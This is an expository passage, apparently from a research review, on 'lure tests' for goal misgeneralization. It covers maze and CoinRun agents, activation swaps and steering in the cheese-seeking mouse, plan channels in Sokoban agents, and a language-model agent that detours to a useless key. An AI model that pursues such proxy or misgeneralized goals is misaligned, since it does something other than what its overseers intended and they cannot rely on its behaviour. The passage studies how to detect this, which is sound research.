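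An agent trained without loops may also fail simply because the test is too far from its training. Adding a few loops to the training mazes may be enough to fix this. Knutson and colleagues greatly improved accuracy by opening each wall between neighbouring cells with a probability of 1%. A 9×9 maze has 16 such walls, so only about 15% of the training mazes would have contained a loop. But as they added more loops, the networks became worse at solving larger mazes, and the networks' answers no longer matched any method the researchers could identify. A mouse trained with loops may likewise find routes differently from the original mouse.

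## Turning choices into a measure of attraction

A lure test produces hundreds of recorded maze runs, which the experimenter has to reduce to a few numbers. What the experimenter counts can create an apparent preference or hide a real one.

### What to record in each run

The main measure is how often the agent reaches each object first. If the run continues, later contacts need a separate count, since the agent may reach the second object only because it is close to the first.

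Runs in which the agent reaches neither object matter too. For every pair of objects, Brown and Young recorded the fraction of runs in which the agent reached each object first and the fraction that hit the 200-step limit without contact. Suppose an agent reaches object A first in 45 runs, B in 15 and neither in 40. It chose A in 75% of the 60 runs with a contact, but reporting only that figure would leave out the other 40. In those 40, the agent may have ignored both objects or got stuck, and a few runs with only the trained goal in the maze would help show which.

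The agent must also be able to reach both objects. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that if a mouse cannot reach the cheese, wandering at random does as well as any other behaviour, so under a careless definition the wandering would count as pursuing the cheese. Brown and Young discarded every maze with an unreachable square.

The time an agent takes to reach an object indicates whether the contact was deliberate. In the small mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, even a randomly moving agent usually reached an object, but it took 96 steps on average, compared with 4 for a trained agent. The average can mislead when an agent sometimes gets stuck. An agent that takes 4 steps in 60% of mazes and stays stuck until the 500-step limit in the rest has a mean of about 200 and a median of 4. Ramanauskas and Şimşek rarely saw this, but reporting the median and the number of stuck runs is easy.

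Finally, the experimenter should note whether one object blocks the way to the other. Langosco and colleagues apparently excluded only the runs in which the line blocks the gem, which raises the score of a mouse with no preference above 50%. Suppose each kind of blocking occurs in 10 of 100 mazes, so that 90 remain after the exclusion. A mouse that always heads for the gem reaches it first in all 90. One that always heads for the line still touches the gem first in the 10 where the gem is in the way, and one that heads for each object half the time reaches the gem first in 50, or 56%. The reported 89% would then lie about three quarters of the way from no preference to full preference for the gem. Excluding mazes with either kind of blocking would return the no-preference score to 50%.

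### Correcting for accidental contact

In a maze with loops, neither object can completely block the other, but an agent may still step on one on its way to the other. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured how often this happens by putting an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object first in about 20% of runs, so they treated 80% as full preference for an object, since even an agent that pursues only that object would score no higher. The invisible-coin comparison in CoinRun works the same way.

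Let c be the accidental contact rate, p the share of runs in which the agent reaches A first, and m the share in which it actually heads for A. Leaving aside runs that reach neither object:

p = m(1 − c) + (1 − m)c

An attraction score that runs from 0 for no preference to 1 for full preference is then:

attraction = 2m − 1 = (p − 0.5) / (0.5 − c)

If c is 20% and the agent reaches A first in 71% of runs, it headed for A in 85% of them. Its attraction to A is then 0.21/0.30, or 0.7. A negative score means the agent prefers B. A score clearly above 1 means it reaches B first less often than it would by accident, so it is probably avoiding B.

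The attraction score is sensitive to the baseline, which is the rate of accidental contact. With the same 71%, a baseline of 15% gives a score of 0.6, and a baseline of 25% gives 0.84. A baseline of 20% measured over 100 runs has a standard error of four percentage points, so the baseline should be measured over about as many runs as the test itself. It also depends on the agent and the mazes. A clumsy agent crosses more squares and touches more things, so it is better to measure the baseline for every agent, with the invisible object in the squares where the lure will later stand.

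Even then the formula is approximate, because it assumes that the chance of an accident doesn't depend on which object the agent heads for or how it chose. An agent that prefers A but goes to B when B is much nearer seldom has to pass one object to reach the other. It makes accidental contact less often than the baseline rate, so the formula overstates its attraction to A.

### Uncertainty about one agent and about its siblings

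The yellow gem's 89% has a 95% interval of roughly 81% to 94%. The interval describes how the same mouse would do in more mazes of the same kind, and it doesn't account for differences between mice trained from different seeds. Langosco and colleagues state that the behaviour was consistent over several seeds, but they don't give a figure for each one.

The two sources of uncertainty can be put into one formula. Let s be the standard deviation of the true preference across seeds, k the number of agents, n the number of mazes per agent, and v the average variance of a single run. The standard error of the average preference is:

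√(s²/k + v/(kn))

More mazes shrink only the second term. Suppose the average preference is 70%, agents from different seeds vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the experimenter can afford 10,000 test runs:

| Agents | Mazes per agent | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 6.3 points |
| 100 | 100 | 2.0 points |

Training takes far more compute than testing, so few experimenters have enough compute for the last row, but the first row is a poor use of 10,000 runs.

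Work outside lure testing suggests that variation between seeds is often a larger problem than sampling error. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that when a language model was trained repeatedly with only the seed changed, the results varied about twice as much as the usual error bar, which covers only sampling, would suggest. *CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks for reinforcement learning, includes a test of how many seeds are enough. The 95% interval around the average score was about ±90% of that score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two of the eight tasks, the first three runs happened to give similar results, but the next 17 did not match them. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) advises that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim, and that even 30 can be too few if a few runs behave very differently from the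 rest.

Agreement among a few agents is weak evidence. If 63% of the agents from some procedure preferred the line, there would still be a 5% chance that three agents picked at random all preferred the gem. For that chance to be 5% with ten agents, the share preferring the line would have to be 26%, and with 100 agents it would have to be 3%.

Averaging over agents can also produce a preference that no agent has. If half the agents strongly prefer the gem and half the line, as can happen when they learn to use different colour channels, the average preference is close to zero. Ramanauskas and Şimşek avoided this by plotting each agent as a dot, with its preference on one axis and its average number of steps on the other. An agent near the middle of the preference axis is capable but has no preference if it takes few steps, and may be lost if it takes many.

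### Scores for 24 objects

In a May 2026 study, Brown and Young turned the choices of 298 agents into scores. In training, each agent had to reach a goal object in an 8×8 maze, earning 1 point for reaching it and losing 0.1 for each step that didn't. The goals combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Twelve agents learned one goal each. The researchers then trained eight copies of each of these agents on a second goal, one for each red or black object, which gave 96 more agents. The other 190 also had an unrewarded distractor in some of their training mazes.

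In the test, each agent ran 100 episodes with every one of the 276 pairs of 24 objects, over 8 million episodes in all. The score model turns the gap between two objects' scores into a probability:

P(A over B) = σ(score A − score B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

This condition is demanding because 24 scores must account for the choice probabilities of all 276 pairs, which ties the pairs together. If an agent picks A over B at odds of 4 to 1 and B over C at 3 to 1, it has to pick A over C at 12 to 1, or 92% of the time.

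Brown and Young fitted the scores with Elo, the rating system used in chess. They treated "reaches neither object" as one more competitor and fixed its score at zero, so a negative score means that an agent was more likely to reach neither object than to reach that one. Most objects had negative scores, which means the agents typically ignored most of what they saw.

To test the scores, the researchers fitted them on three quarters of each agent's pairs and predicted the rest. Excluding pairs with an observed gap under 10 percentage points, the scores identified the more popular object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, with a standard error of 0.18 points. This figure appears in the main analysis, which covers the 108 agents trained without distractors, although the appendix describes the same calculation for the full set. Some of the errors must be noise, because over 100 runs, two equally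 attractive objects would show a gap of 10 points or more about a third of the time.

The study reports no invisible-object baseline, and accidental contact does not fit this model well. Suppose an agent always prefers A to B and B to C, but touches the wrong object by accident in 20% of trials. It would score 80% in both comparisons, so the model would predict 94% for A over C, but the agent can't score above 80% there either. Accidents should rarely reverse the order of two objects, so the 89.73% figure is probably reliable, but the distances between scores are less so.

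To measure how much the agents valued each feature, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects that had it. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and the cross was the strongest feature. For example, an agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things. One exception was an agent trained on a red diamond, which strongly preferred red things and cared only a little for diamonds.

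Agents kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew, and it developed only a weak preference for the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red even more, and valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. Reversing the order of two such goals could therefore change an agent's preferences considerably. Lures for an agent trained in several stages need to include features of its old goals.

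### Predicting the scores from the training history

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences without testing it. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million network parameters with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. The value of an object is:

v = φ · S w

Here φ is a list of ten zeros and ones that records the object's colour and shape. The table S, which is the same for all agents, controls how fast each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the others. In a maze with objects A and B, the predicted chances of reaching A, B or neither are proportional to e^(v_A), e^(v_B) and 1.

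The simulated training adjusts w to increase J = Π + τ·h(Π). Here Π = σ(v) is the chance of reaching the goal, and h(Π) = −Π log Π − (1 − Π) log(1 − Π) is the entropy of the outcome, which is highest when Π = 0.5. The entropy term keeps the goal's value v from growing without limit. The slope of J with respect to Π is 1 + τ log((1 − Π)/Π) = 1 − τv, so v stops changing when it reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ was 0.698, which gives a final value of 1.43 and an 81% chance of reaching the goal.

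Each stage moves w only in the direction Sᵀφ, so for training without distractors the end point has a simple form:

w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · S w₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

Putting the published values of S, τ and the starting point into this formula gives the following values for four objects:

| Object | Before training | After red cross | After blue diamond, then red cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | −1.38 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
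| Blue cross | −1.19 | 0.57 | 2.21 |
| Red diamond | −1.76 | −0.94 | 0.39 |
| Blue diamond | −1.57 | −1.80 | 1.17 |

The agent trained only on the red cross should prefer a blue cross to a red diamond by about 4.5 to 1, which is the dominance of shape over colour. In the last column, the blue diamond keeps most of its value because it doesn't appear in the second stage, so the agent isn't trained to stop pursuing it. The blue cross ranks above the current goal because it combines a feature from each stage. These are the model's predictions, and the last one would make a good lure test because the agent should choose an object it was never rewarded for over the one it was most recently trained to reach.

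The method uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, whereas a separate score for every agent and object would require 7,152. Brown and Young measured its errors with KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the observed ones. The average error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for a model that gives every outcome the same probability and 0.092 for separately fitted scores. For training histories left out of the fit, it was 0.153. When they fitted the method only on agents with one training stage and applied it to agents with two, the error was 0.185. A version that was given only the latest goal scored 0.264 on this test, so the earlier goal matters. A version that included both goals but not their order did nearly as well as the full method on the whole data set, so order seems to matter much less overall than the reversals suggest.

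The biggest limitation is that Brown and Young trained each agent from a single seed. They argue that the many similar training histories serve much the same purpose as extra seeds. That is reasonable for averages over many agents, such as the preference for shape over colour, but less convincing for the comparison between the red-cross agent and the red-diamond agent, since Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that a new seed alone can reverse a preference. All the agents also had the same type of network and learning algorithm, in one kind of maze, with at most two stages. Brown and Young attribute the dominance of shape to the convolutional network. Adding up feature values might also fail for goals that depend on a combination of features, such as "red, but only if it is a cross".

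### Consistent choices without a route

The formula v = φ · S w takes colour and shape into account, but not walls, distances or corridors. It predicts the agents' choices fairly well without representing any route, so consistent choices are not evidence that the agents represent one.

In mazes with as few walls as Brown and Young's, an agent that steps towards the most valuable object and slides along walls would probably score nearly the same as one that searches for the shortest route to it.

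Combining the runs into one score also hides evidence that might separate the two. Each pair's 100 runs used different mazes, with the objects at different distances. A planner that discounts future reward should sometimes take the less valuable object when the route to it is much shorter, but the pair's total does not show when this happened. The experimenter should therefore record the objects' positions, the straight-line distances, the route lengths and the agent's path for every run.

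Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, give an example of consistent choice in an animal with only 302 neurons. The researchers held each worm at the border between two streams of bacteria, one more nutritious than the other, and counted how often it swallowed in each. When they thinned a stream, the worm had to swallow more often to get the same amount of food from it. They then applied a test from economics that looks for contradictions, such as choosing mixture A when a better version of mixture B was available, and choosing B when a better version of A was available. They found none, so the worms chose as if they were maximizing a consistent measure of value. The worms made these choices by steering. As a worm's head swings from side to side, it bends further towards the side where the attractive smell is getting stronger.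 Katzen and colleagues state that such consistency neither requires reasoning nor shows that it took place.

The researchers' checks are also useful for lure tests. A worm choosing at random would have passed the test on the original seven combinations of prices 87% of the time, so passing was weak evidence of consistent choice. The researchers therefore used curves fitted to the worms' choices to predict what the worms would do on a stricter set of 11 combinations. A random chooser would pass that set only 6% of the time, while the real worms' predicted chance of passing was at least 98%. Each worm faced only one combination, so these results show consistency only in the worms' average choices.

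Lure tests with few objects have the same weakness. If a coin toss decided an agent's preference in each pair, three objects would still form a consistent ranking 75% of the time, four objects 37.5% and five about 12%. With 24 objects, as in Brown and Young's study, a consistent ranking is very unlikely to be luck. Their evidence for stable targets is therefore strong, but it doesn't show how the agents find their way.

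A preference can be steady even when it is inefficient. *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a post based on a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes an agent trained to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before reaching a gem. The test maze had no locks, so the agent could go straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time. This rules out an agent that simply plans the quickest route to the gem. The result doesn't show whether the agent planned a route to the blue key or chose its moves some other way.

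Psychologists usually require more than a steady preference before they call behaviour goal-directed. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) explains that they change the reward and see whether the animal adjusts. If someone moves the water in a maze and a rat stops going to the old place after very little retraining, that is evidence that the rat had a goal. If it keeps going there, it probably has a habit. This test is better than counting choices, but it only separates goals from habits, so an agent that follows features can also pass it. A mouse that approaches anything yellow will stop going to the old corner as soon as the yellow object moves, without comparing any routes.

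## Checking inside the network what the lure activates

An experimenter with access to the network can check whether the lure produces the same activations as the goal, and whether anything later in the network depends on the route to the lure. The agent's choices in a maze often leave both questions open. Activations that merely accompany the lure are weak evidence, because a network can hold information that it never uses. A better test is to change the activations and see whether the agent's move changes too.

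Most of the maze agents described so far have convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a network channel, that responds to some pattern wherever it occurs in the image. Network channels are different from colour channels, which are part of the input image.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Mini and colleagues examined the network of the mouse trained with cheese in the top right 5×5 region. The network has 15 convolutional layers. About halfway through, it has 128 channels of 16×16 activations each, or 32,768 activations. The researchers inspected these channels by eye and found 11 with positive activations at the position of the cheese. When they moved the cheese, the activations moved with it.

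To find out what the network uses these channels for, they ran it on one maze, copied the activations of the 11 channels, and inserted them while the network was processing another. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, activations from a maze with cheese in the same place should make no difference, even if all the walls are different. Activations from a maze with cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese had moved.

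Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most probable move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese positions differed and in 11% when they matched. This difference means that disruption from inserting activations from another maze can't fully explain the 40%. But the 11% suggests that the channels carry a little information besides the position of the cheese.

The effect looks smaller when averaged over every open square in 30 mazes. The table gives the average change in the mouse's move probabilities.

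| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The researchers had expected a clearer result, but most squares in a maze are in corridors, where the cheese's position often doesn't affect the best move. An average over all squares can therefore hide a large change at the few where it does. The other channels are a useful control, because swapping them had about the same effect wherever the cheese was.

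### Redirecting the mouse with one activation

The researchers then tried to move the mouse's target without moving the cheese. They set a single activation in one of the 11 channels, channel 55, to a large positive value. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited activation.

To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each open square in turn and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to it. In 13×13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These figures are per-move averages, not the rate at which the mouse reaches the square. If every correct move had a probability of 0.695, the mouse would make ten correct moves in a row about 2.6% of the time, though it might still arrive after some detours.

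Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of passing on the position of the cheese. The edits also worked less well when the target was far from the path to the top right corner. While discussing the results, one of the researchers estimated off the cuff that the edits succeeded roughly 50% of the time for targets at the top left and 14% for targets at the bottom right. The mouse often ignores real cheese far from that path too, so the weakness may come from how the mouse uses the position rather than from the edits.

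When the edit works, the mouse navigates the corridors to an empty spot. The network's later layers must therefore be able to combine a new target position with the layout of the walls. This is not yet evidence of search, because any navigation method that uses a target position could be redirected the same way, including one that moves toward the target and slides along walls.

### A location or a motive

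Mini and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. A reader of their online post asked why they did not say that it encodes the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. Channel 55 changes when someone moves the cheese, as a belief about the cheese's location should, whereas a desire for cheese should stay the same.

One of the researchers replied that "motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the mouse to a place that moves with the cheese. Any motivation, broken down far enough, consists of parts that do not look like motivations. Another reply was that several channels encode the cheese's position but seem to push the mouse toward it under slightly different conditions. For example, editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, while editing channel 42 had an effect only in certain parts of the maze.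 The reader accepted that motivations reduce to simpler parts, but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a smarter agent with complicated plans.

The reader's description fits the evidence better. None of these experiments isolates a part of the network that makes cheese attractive, and the researchers acknowledged that they did not yet understand how the later layers use the channels. Another of their experiments also supports that description. They recorded the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese, then subtracted it as the mouse moved through the maze. The mouse mostly ignored the cheese, and in many mazes it behaved as if the cheese were absent. Adding the difference, however, did not make the mouse more likely to go to the cheese. This should have had some effect if the difference controlled how strongly the mouse pursued cheese,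 but little if it controlled whether the mouse registered cheese at that spot, because the mouse had already registered the cheese.

This distinction is easier to test in some networks. In language models, attention heads collect information from earlier parts of a text. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes one kind of swap that changes what a head searches for and another that changes what it retrieves. The mouse's convolutional network has no such ready-made division, so an experimenter would have to find the later weights that turn a position into a tendency to move towards it.

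A lure test can use the cheese-tracking channels even if they encode only a location. If a lure activates them as cheese does, the network is passing on the lure's position as it would the cheese's. The agent could be mistaking the lure for cheese or pursuing a target broad enough to include both, just as activity in the frog's brain could represent "fly" or "small dark moving thing". Internal evidence can show whether the network distinguishes the lure from cheese, but if it doesn't, the evidence can't settle whether the shared state represents cheese or something broader.

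An object can also influence the network without attracting the agent. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made saliency maps for a similar maze network. These maps highlight the parts of the picture that most affect the network's output. In one maze the cheese stood out on the map, but the mouse moved away from it, towards the top right corner. One maze proves little about the network, but it shows that a bright spot over a lure does not measure attraction.

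### Channels that point up or right

A later analysis of the mouse that Mini and colleagues studied looked at the last convolutional layer, just before the part of the network that chooses a move. It began with two mazes that differed in the position of one wall, which decided whether the route to the cheese started upwards or to the right. In these mazes and rotated copies of them, the activations of channel 121 added up to more than 35 when the route started upwards, and to less than 11 otherwise. Channel 73 did the same for routes that started to the right.

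These channels reliably pointed to the cheese in mazes where it was in its training region, but when it was elsewhere, they often pointed along the route to the top right corner instead. The following figures are for mice at a decision square with a total above 30 in channel 73.

| Position of the cheese | Route to the cheese starts to the right | Mouse goes right |
|---|---|---|
| In the training region | 98% | 98% |
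| Elsewhere | 33% | 98% |

The final layers responded to the channel the same way in both sets of mazes. The place the channel pointed to differed between the two sets, so at least part of the misgeneralization arises earlier in the network. The comparison is not entirely fair because the decision square is usually closer to the cheese when the cheese is in the training region.

In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, the mouse reached the cheese 52% of the time with channel 121 set to zero, compared with 40% normally. This is causal evidence that the channel pushes the mouse upwards. The mouse starts at the bottom left, so weakening any upward push should help it reach the bottom right, even if the edit didn't correct the mouse's goal.

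The cheese was in the same place in both mazes, so a channel that followed the straight-line direction to it would have responded identically. The responses differed, so the network has taken at least one wall into account by the last convolutional layer. Little of this can have happened by halfway through the network, because each filter passes information only a short distance. Even cheese in the middle of the picture can affect only 100 of the 256 activations in a channel at that point.

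The network may only be checking which neighbouring squares are open if the decisive wall is right next to the mouse, but it needs something closer to a whole route if the wall is far away. An experimenter could gradually move the decisive wall away from the mouse, keep the surrounding squares the same, and note the distance at which channel 121 stops responding. The direction channels are good evidence that the network uses walls, but nobody seems to have published this test, so it's still unclear how far ahead the network looks.

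### The same channels for three keys and a gem

A lure and a goal can also activate the same channels without being interchangeable, as in the agent trained to collect a blue, a green and a red key before a gem. In 2026, its developers published their findings on its network, which has only five convolutional layers.

Researchers put the agent at the base of a T-shaped maze and recorded one walk to the object at the end of an arm. At each step, they gave the network four versions of the same picture, differing only in the object at the end of the arm: a blue key, a green key, a red key or a gem. Any difference in the activations therefore had to come from the object.

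The cheese-tracking channels responded to all four objects, at different average strengths, rather than each object having its own group of channels. During the walk, their activations rose and fell in almost the same way for every object, with an average correlation of 0.956 in the third convolutional layer and 0.931 in the fourth.

If strength determines which object the agent pursues, changing the strength should change the agent's choice. The researchers tested this in a maze with four open arms and one object in each. The agent usually took the blue key first. When they added 4.8 to every activation in the fourth layer, it took the green key first 94% of the time. When they subtracted 5.8, it took the red key first 52% of the time. It could still navigate in both cases.

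Strongly negative activations seem to mark the regions the agent still has to visit. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 as the agent collected the objects. Adding a constant may therefore make the activations resemble those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. This does not explain why subtracting a constant leads the agent to the red key, which the researchers were also unsure about.

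The researchers also set the activations in chosen regions to zero, a value within their normal range. The agent then avoided those regions in every trial, whichever object was there. Setting activations to zero gives better evidence of how the network normally works than adding a constant everywhere, which can put the network into states that never occur in play. Most of the results come from one stage in the training of one agent, and nobody has shown that larger networks work the same way.

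### Swapping in a lure

The swap at the end of the corridor would suit a lure test well. Nobody seems to have published such a test with a lure, so the following is a proposal.

The experimenter records a walk towards the trained goal, then gives the network four versions of the same series of pictures, with the goal, the lure, a control object of similar size and contrast, or nothing at the end of the corridor. If the network has no memory, the experimenter can swap the object in each picture separately. A network with memory has to see the same object from the first step, or its memory will mix two objects.

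Subtracting the activations for the empty corridor leaves the response to each object. Let **g** be the list of these differences for the goal and **l** the list for the lure. A simple measure of how much of the goal's response the lure produces is:

s = (**l** · **g**) / (**g** · **g**)

The value of s is 1 if the lure produces exactly the goal's response and 0 if the two responses have nothing in common. If a channel's average activation is 10 for the empty corridor, 30 for the goal, 26 for the lure and 12 for the control object, then s for that channel alone is 16/20, or 0.8, for the lure and 2/20, or 0.1, for the control. The remainder, **l** − s**g**, also needs checking, because a lure could produce the goal's full response plus something that distinguishes the lure from the goal. In the key-collecting agent, a comparison that ignored strength would have made all four objects look the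 same.

The next step is to test whether any difference between the activations for the goal and the lure affects the agent's choice. The experimenter puts the goal in one arm of a fork and the lure in the other, at equal distances. If the agent prefers the goal, the experimenter replaces the lure's activations with those the goal produces in the same place. If the agent then chooses the lure's arm about half the time, the edited channels carried the difference that affected its choice. If it still avoids the lure, either the difference lies elsewhere or the network doesn't use it in this way. As a control, the experimenter inserts activations from another maze with the lure in the same place, to measure how often the insertion alone changes the choice.

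Two lures for the yellow-line mouse, a green line and a yellow gem, illustrate how the results might look. On a black background, an agent that uses only the green colour channel can't tell a green line from a yellow one, so s should be 1 from the first layer onwards. A yellow gem has a different shape, so early layers will probably respond to it differently. If that difference disappears before the layers that choose the move, the agent can't use shape to choose between the gem and the line. If it survives and the agent uses it to prefer the gem, it is hard to argue that the agent mistook the gem for the line.

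A failed swap is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the network may hold the same information in several places. In a language-model agent on a grid, replacing one layer's activations never changed the action in 456 attempts, while replacing all layers' activations always did, according to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026).

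### Plans that grow inside Sokoban agents

The swap can show what an agent treats as its goal, but evidence that it searches has to concern the route. The best evidence so far comes from agents that play Sokoban, the box-pushing game. Bush and colleagues trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to predict from the activations at each square the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes that received the picture of the board instead of the activations did much worse, so the original probes were not just computing the plan themselves.

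To test whether the agent uses these plans, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent to walk, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers edited the activations so that the squares on the short route read as "never" and the first square of the long route read as the direction to take. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, across the network's three layers.

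| Plan edited | Using the probes' directions | Using random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| Box's path | 56–81% | 4–32% |

In the examples the researchers give, the rest of the decoded plan changed to match the edit, so the agent was not just following an altered first move. They also made the agent stand still for five steps before acting. The decoded plans became more accurate during the wait, as expected if the agent was still working on them.

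These experiments show that the agent has plans and uses them, but not how the network builds them. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of that process in the weights of a similar agent. They found channels that each stand for a direction. A high activation at a square means that a box or the agent will move from there in that direction.

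The plan starts as short pieces of path next to the boxes and the targets. Filters then extend the pieces one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet. A wall produces negative activations, which travel back along a blocked path and erase it so that another can take its place. When the researchers forced the activations at a wall to be positive, the plan went through it. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

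The agent depends most on the channels that hold the plan. Erasing the stored contents of these 59 channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased explains the difference only partly. Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers improve the agent. It had trained only on 10×10 boards, but it solved a 40×40 level after they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4. They found the same main mechanisms in four other agents trained from different seeds.

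Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that searches on behalf of its own objective. The case for search is strong, because the network represents possible paths, extends them by the game's rules, discards those that fail and picks among the rest. It is more debatable whether the network has an explicit objective, which Hubinger and colleagues require of a mesa-optimizer. Training penalized the agent for every step, but the path channels do not record the length of a path. The agent tends to choose the shorter of two paths because the pieces of a shorter path usually meet first.

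Neither study used a lure, and the agents in both pursued the intended goal. A lure might work on the agent that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, because it receives coloured pixels and its targets are red. An experimenter could add a reddish square that is not a target and check whether a planned path starts to extend backwards from it inside the network. This would show the lure's effect on planning even if the agent never pushed a box there. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes re-targeting as infeasible in this game, so behaviour alone might miss the effect.

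### Rules that anyone can read

At the other extreme, some policies are simple enough to read in full. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) presents a way to train decision trees by reinforcement learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about what the agent observes and ends in an action. Researchers often train a network and then fit a tree to imitate it, but the tree may differ from the network. With this method the tree itself is the policy, so its rules fully explain what the agent does.

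One such agent had to reach a goal in a small grid world without stepping into lava. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava was always in the same place. The agent solved this task consistently. Its tree contained little more than rules to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava. It had no rule for planning a route, and it did not need to recognize the goal. When the researchers moved the goal or the lava, the agent got stuck, as its rules suggested it would. A new tree trained with random positions learned to recognize the goal and walk into it.

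The paper calls the first agent's failure goal misgeneralization. By the stricter standard of Shah and colleagues, an agent that gets stuck does not qualify, and neither did their agent with the flipped view. The case is still a useful warning for lure tests, because it shows that an agent can have an excellent training score without pursuing any object. This agent would probably ignore a lure for the same reason it ignored the goal, so ignoring the lure would not be evidence that it pursues the intended goal.

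Reading the rules was enough to expose the problem before any test. In most networks, though, an experimenter has only partial internal evidence and has to combine it with the agent's choices. The table below shows which conclusion each combination supports. More than one column can apply to the same agent, since a network might treat the lure and the goal alike and also plan a route to the lure.

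| Behaviour | Swapping lure and goal activations makes no difference | The lure has a distinct representation, and editing it changes the choice | The network holds a plan to the lure, and editing the plan changes the route | Nobody has found a plan in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goes straight to the lure** | A target that includes both objects, or mistaken recognition | A misgeneralized target, if the real goal was equally available | Search for a route to the lure | Feature-following, or search that the experimenter missed |
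| **Takes a long detour to the lure** | The same two explanations, with some ability to get around walls | A misgeneralized target that the agent can pursue around walls | Search, with agreement between behaviour and internal evidence | A good heuristic such as wall-following, or search that the experimenter missed |
| **Ignores the lure** | Another target, such as a corner, outweighs both objects | The agent distinguishes the lure from its target, or avoids the lure | Search that considered the lure before another target won | No conclusion about search, and no evidence that the agent pursues the intended goal |

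## Lure tests on language-model agents and robots

The mouse in the maze and the CoinRun agent each learned one goal from reward, and experimenters could not instruct them to pursue another. Language-model agents and recent robots receive their goals in words, so an experimenter can change the intended goal by changing the instruction and keep the scene fixed.

When a goal is given in words, a distractor can also resemble it in more ways. For a robot arm told to pick up a lemon, a yellow bottle matches the goal in appearance and a lime matches it in meaning. A key looks nothing like an exit, but it matches one in its usual role, since a player should reach both in most games. The possible matches depend on the agent's input. A language model that reads a maze as text receives each symbol as a separate unit without a visible shape, so the letters C and G, which look similar to a person, do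 not look similar to the model.

### A key with no door

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests a distractor that resembles the goal in its role. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. At every step it received a text map of a grid, wrote some reasoning and named a move. The prompt told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, now useless, on the grid.

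The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17%. Of its non-optimal moves, 75% went towards the key. In another set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal, with the key on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of those runs.

Interpreting the 75% requires knowing how often an agent that ignores keys would move towards one by chance. Suppose the goal lies up and to the right in an open room, so that the non-optimal moves are down and left. If the key is down and to the left, 100% of random mistakes lead towards it. The figure falls to 50% if the key is down and to the right, and to 0% if the key lies between the agent and the goal. The chance rate therefore depends on where the keys were, and the study does not report it. Running the same grids without a key and counting the mistakes that lead towards the empty square could provide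 it, as in the invisible-coin comparison.

The 75% is also based on few moves. The agent's moves were optimal 97.2% of the time, so 100 runs of about ten moves each would contain fewer than 30 mistakes. A detour to the key adds mistakes only on the way out, because once the agent has the key, the shortest route to the goal includes the way back. The 17% and the 75% are therefore partly the same observation.

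On the two-route grids, the agent's 67.3% rate of picking up the key may not show a preference for it. Over about 100 independent runs, that rate would be clearly above 50%, but 50% is the chance rate only if the agent takes one route per run. The agent failed to reach the goal within 30 moves in 28.6% of these runs, and a lost agent may wander over both routes. If every failed run crossed the key's square, an agent with no preference would pick up the key in about 64% of runs. That assumption is extreme, but the successful runs still need a separate count.

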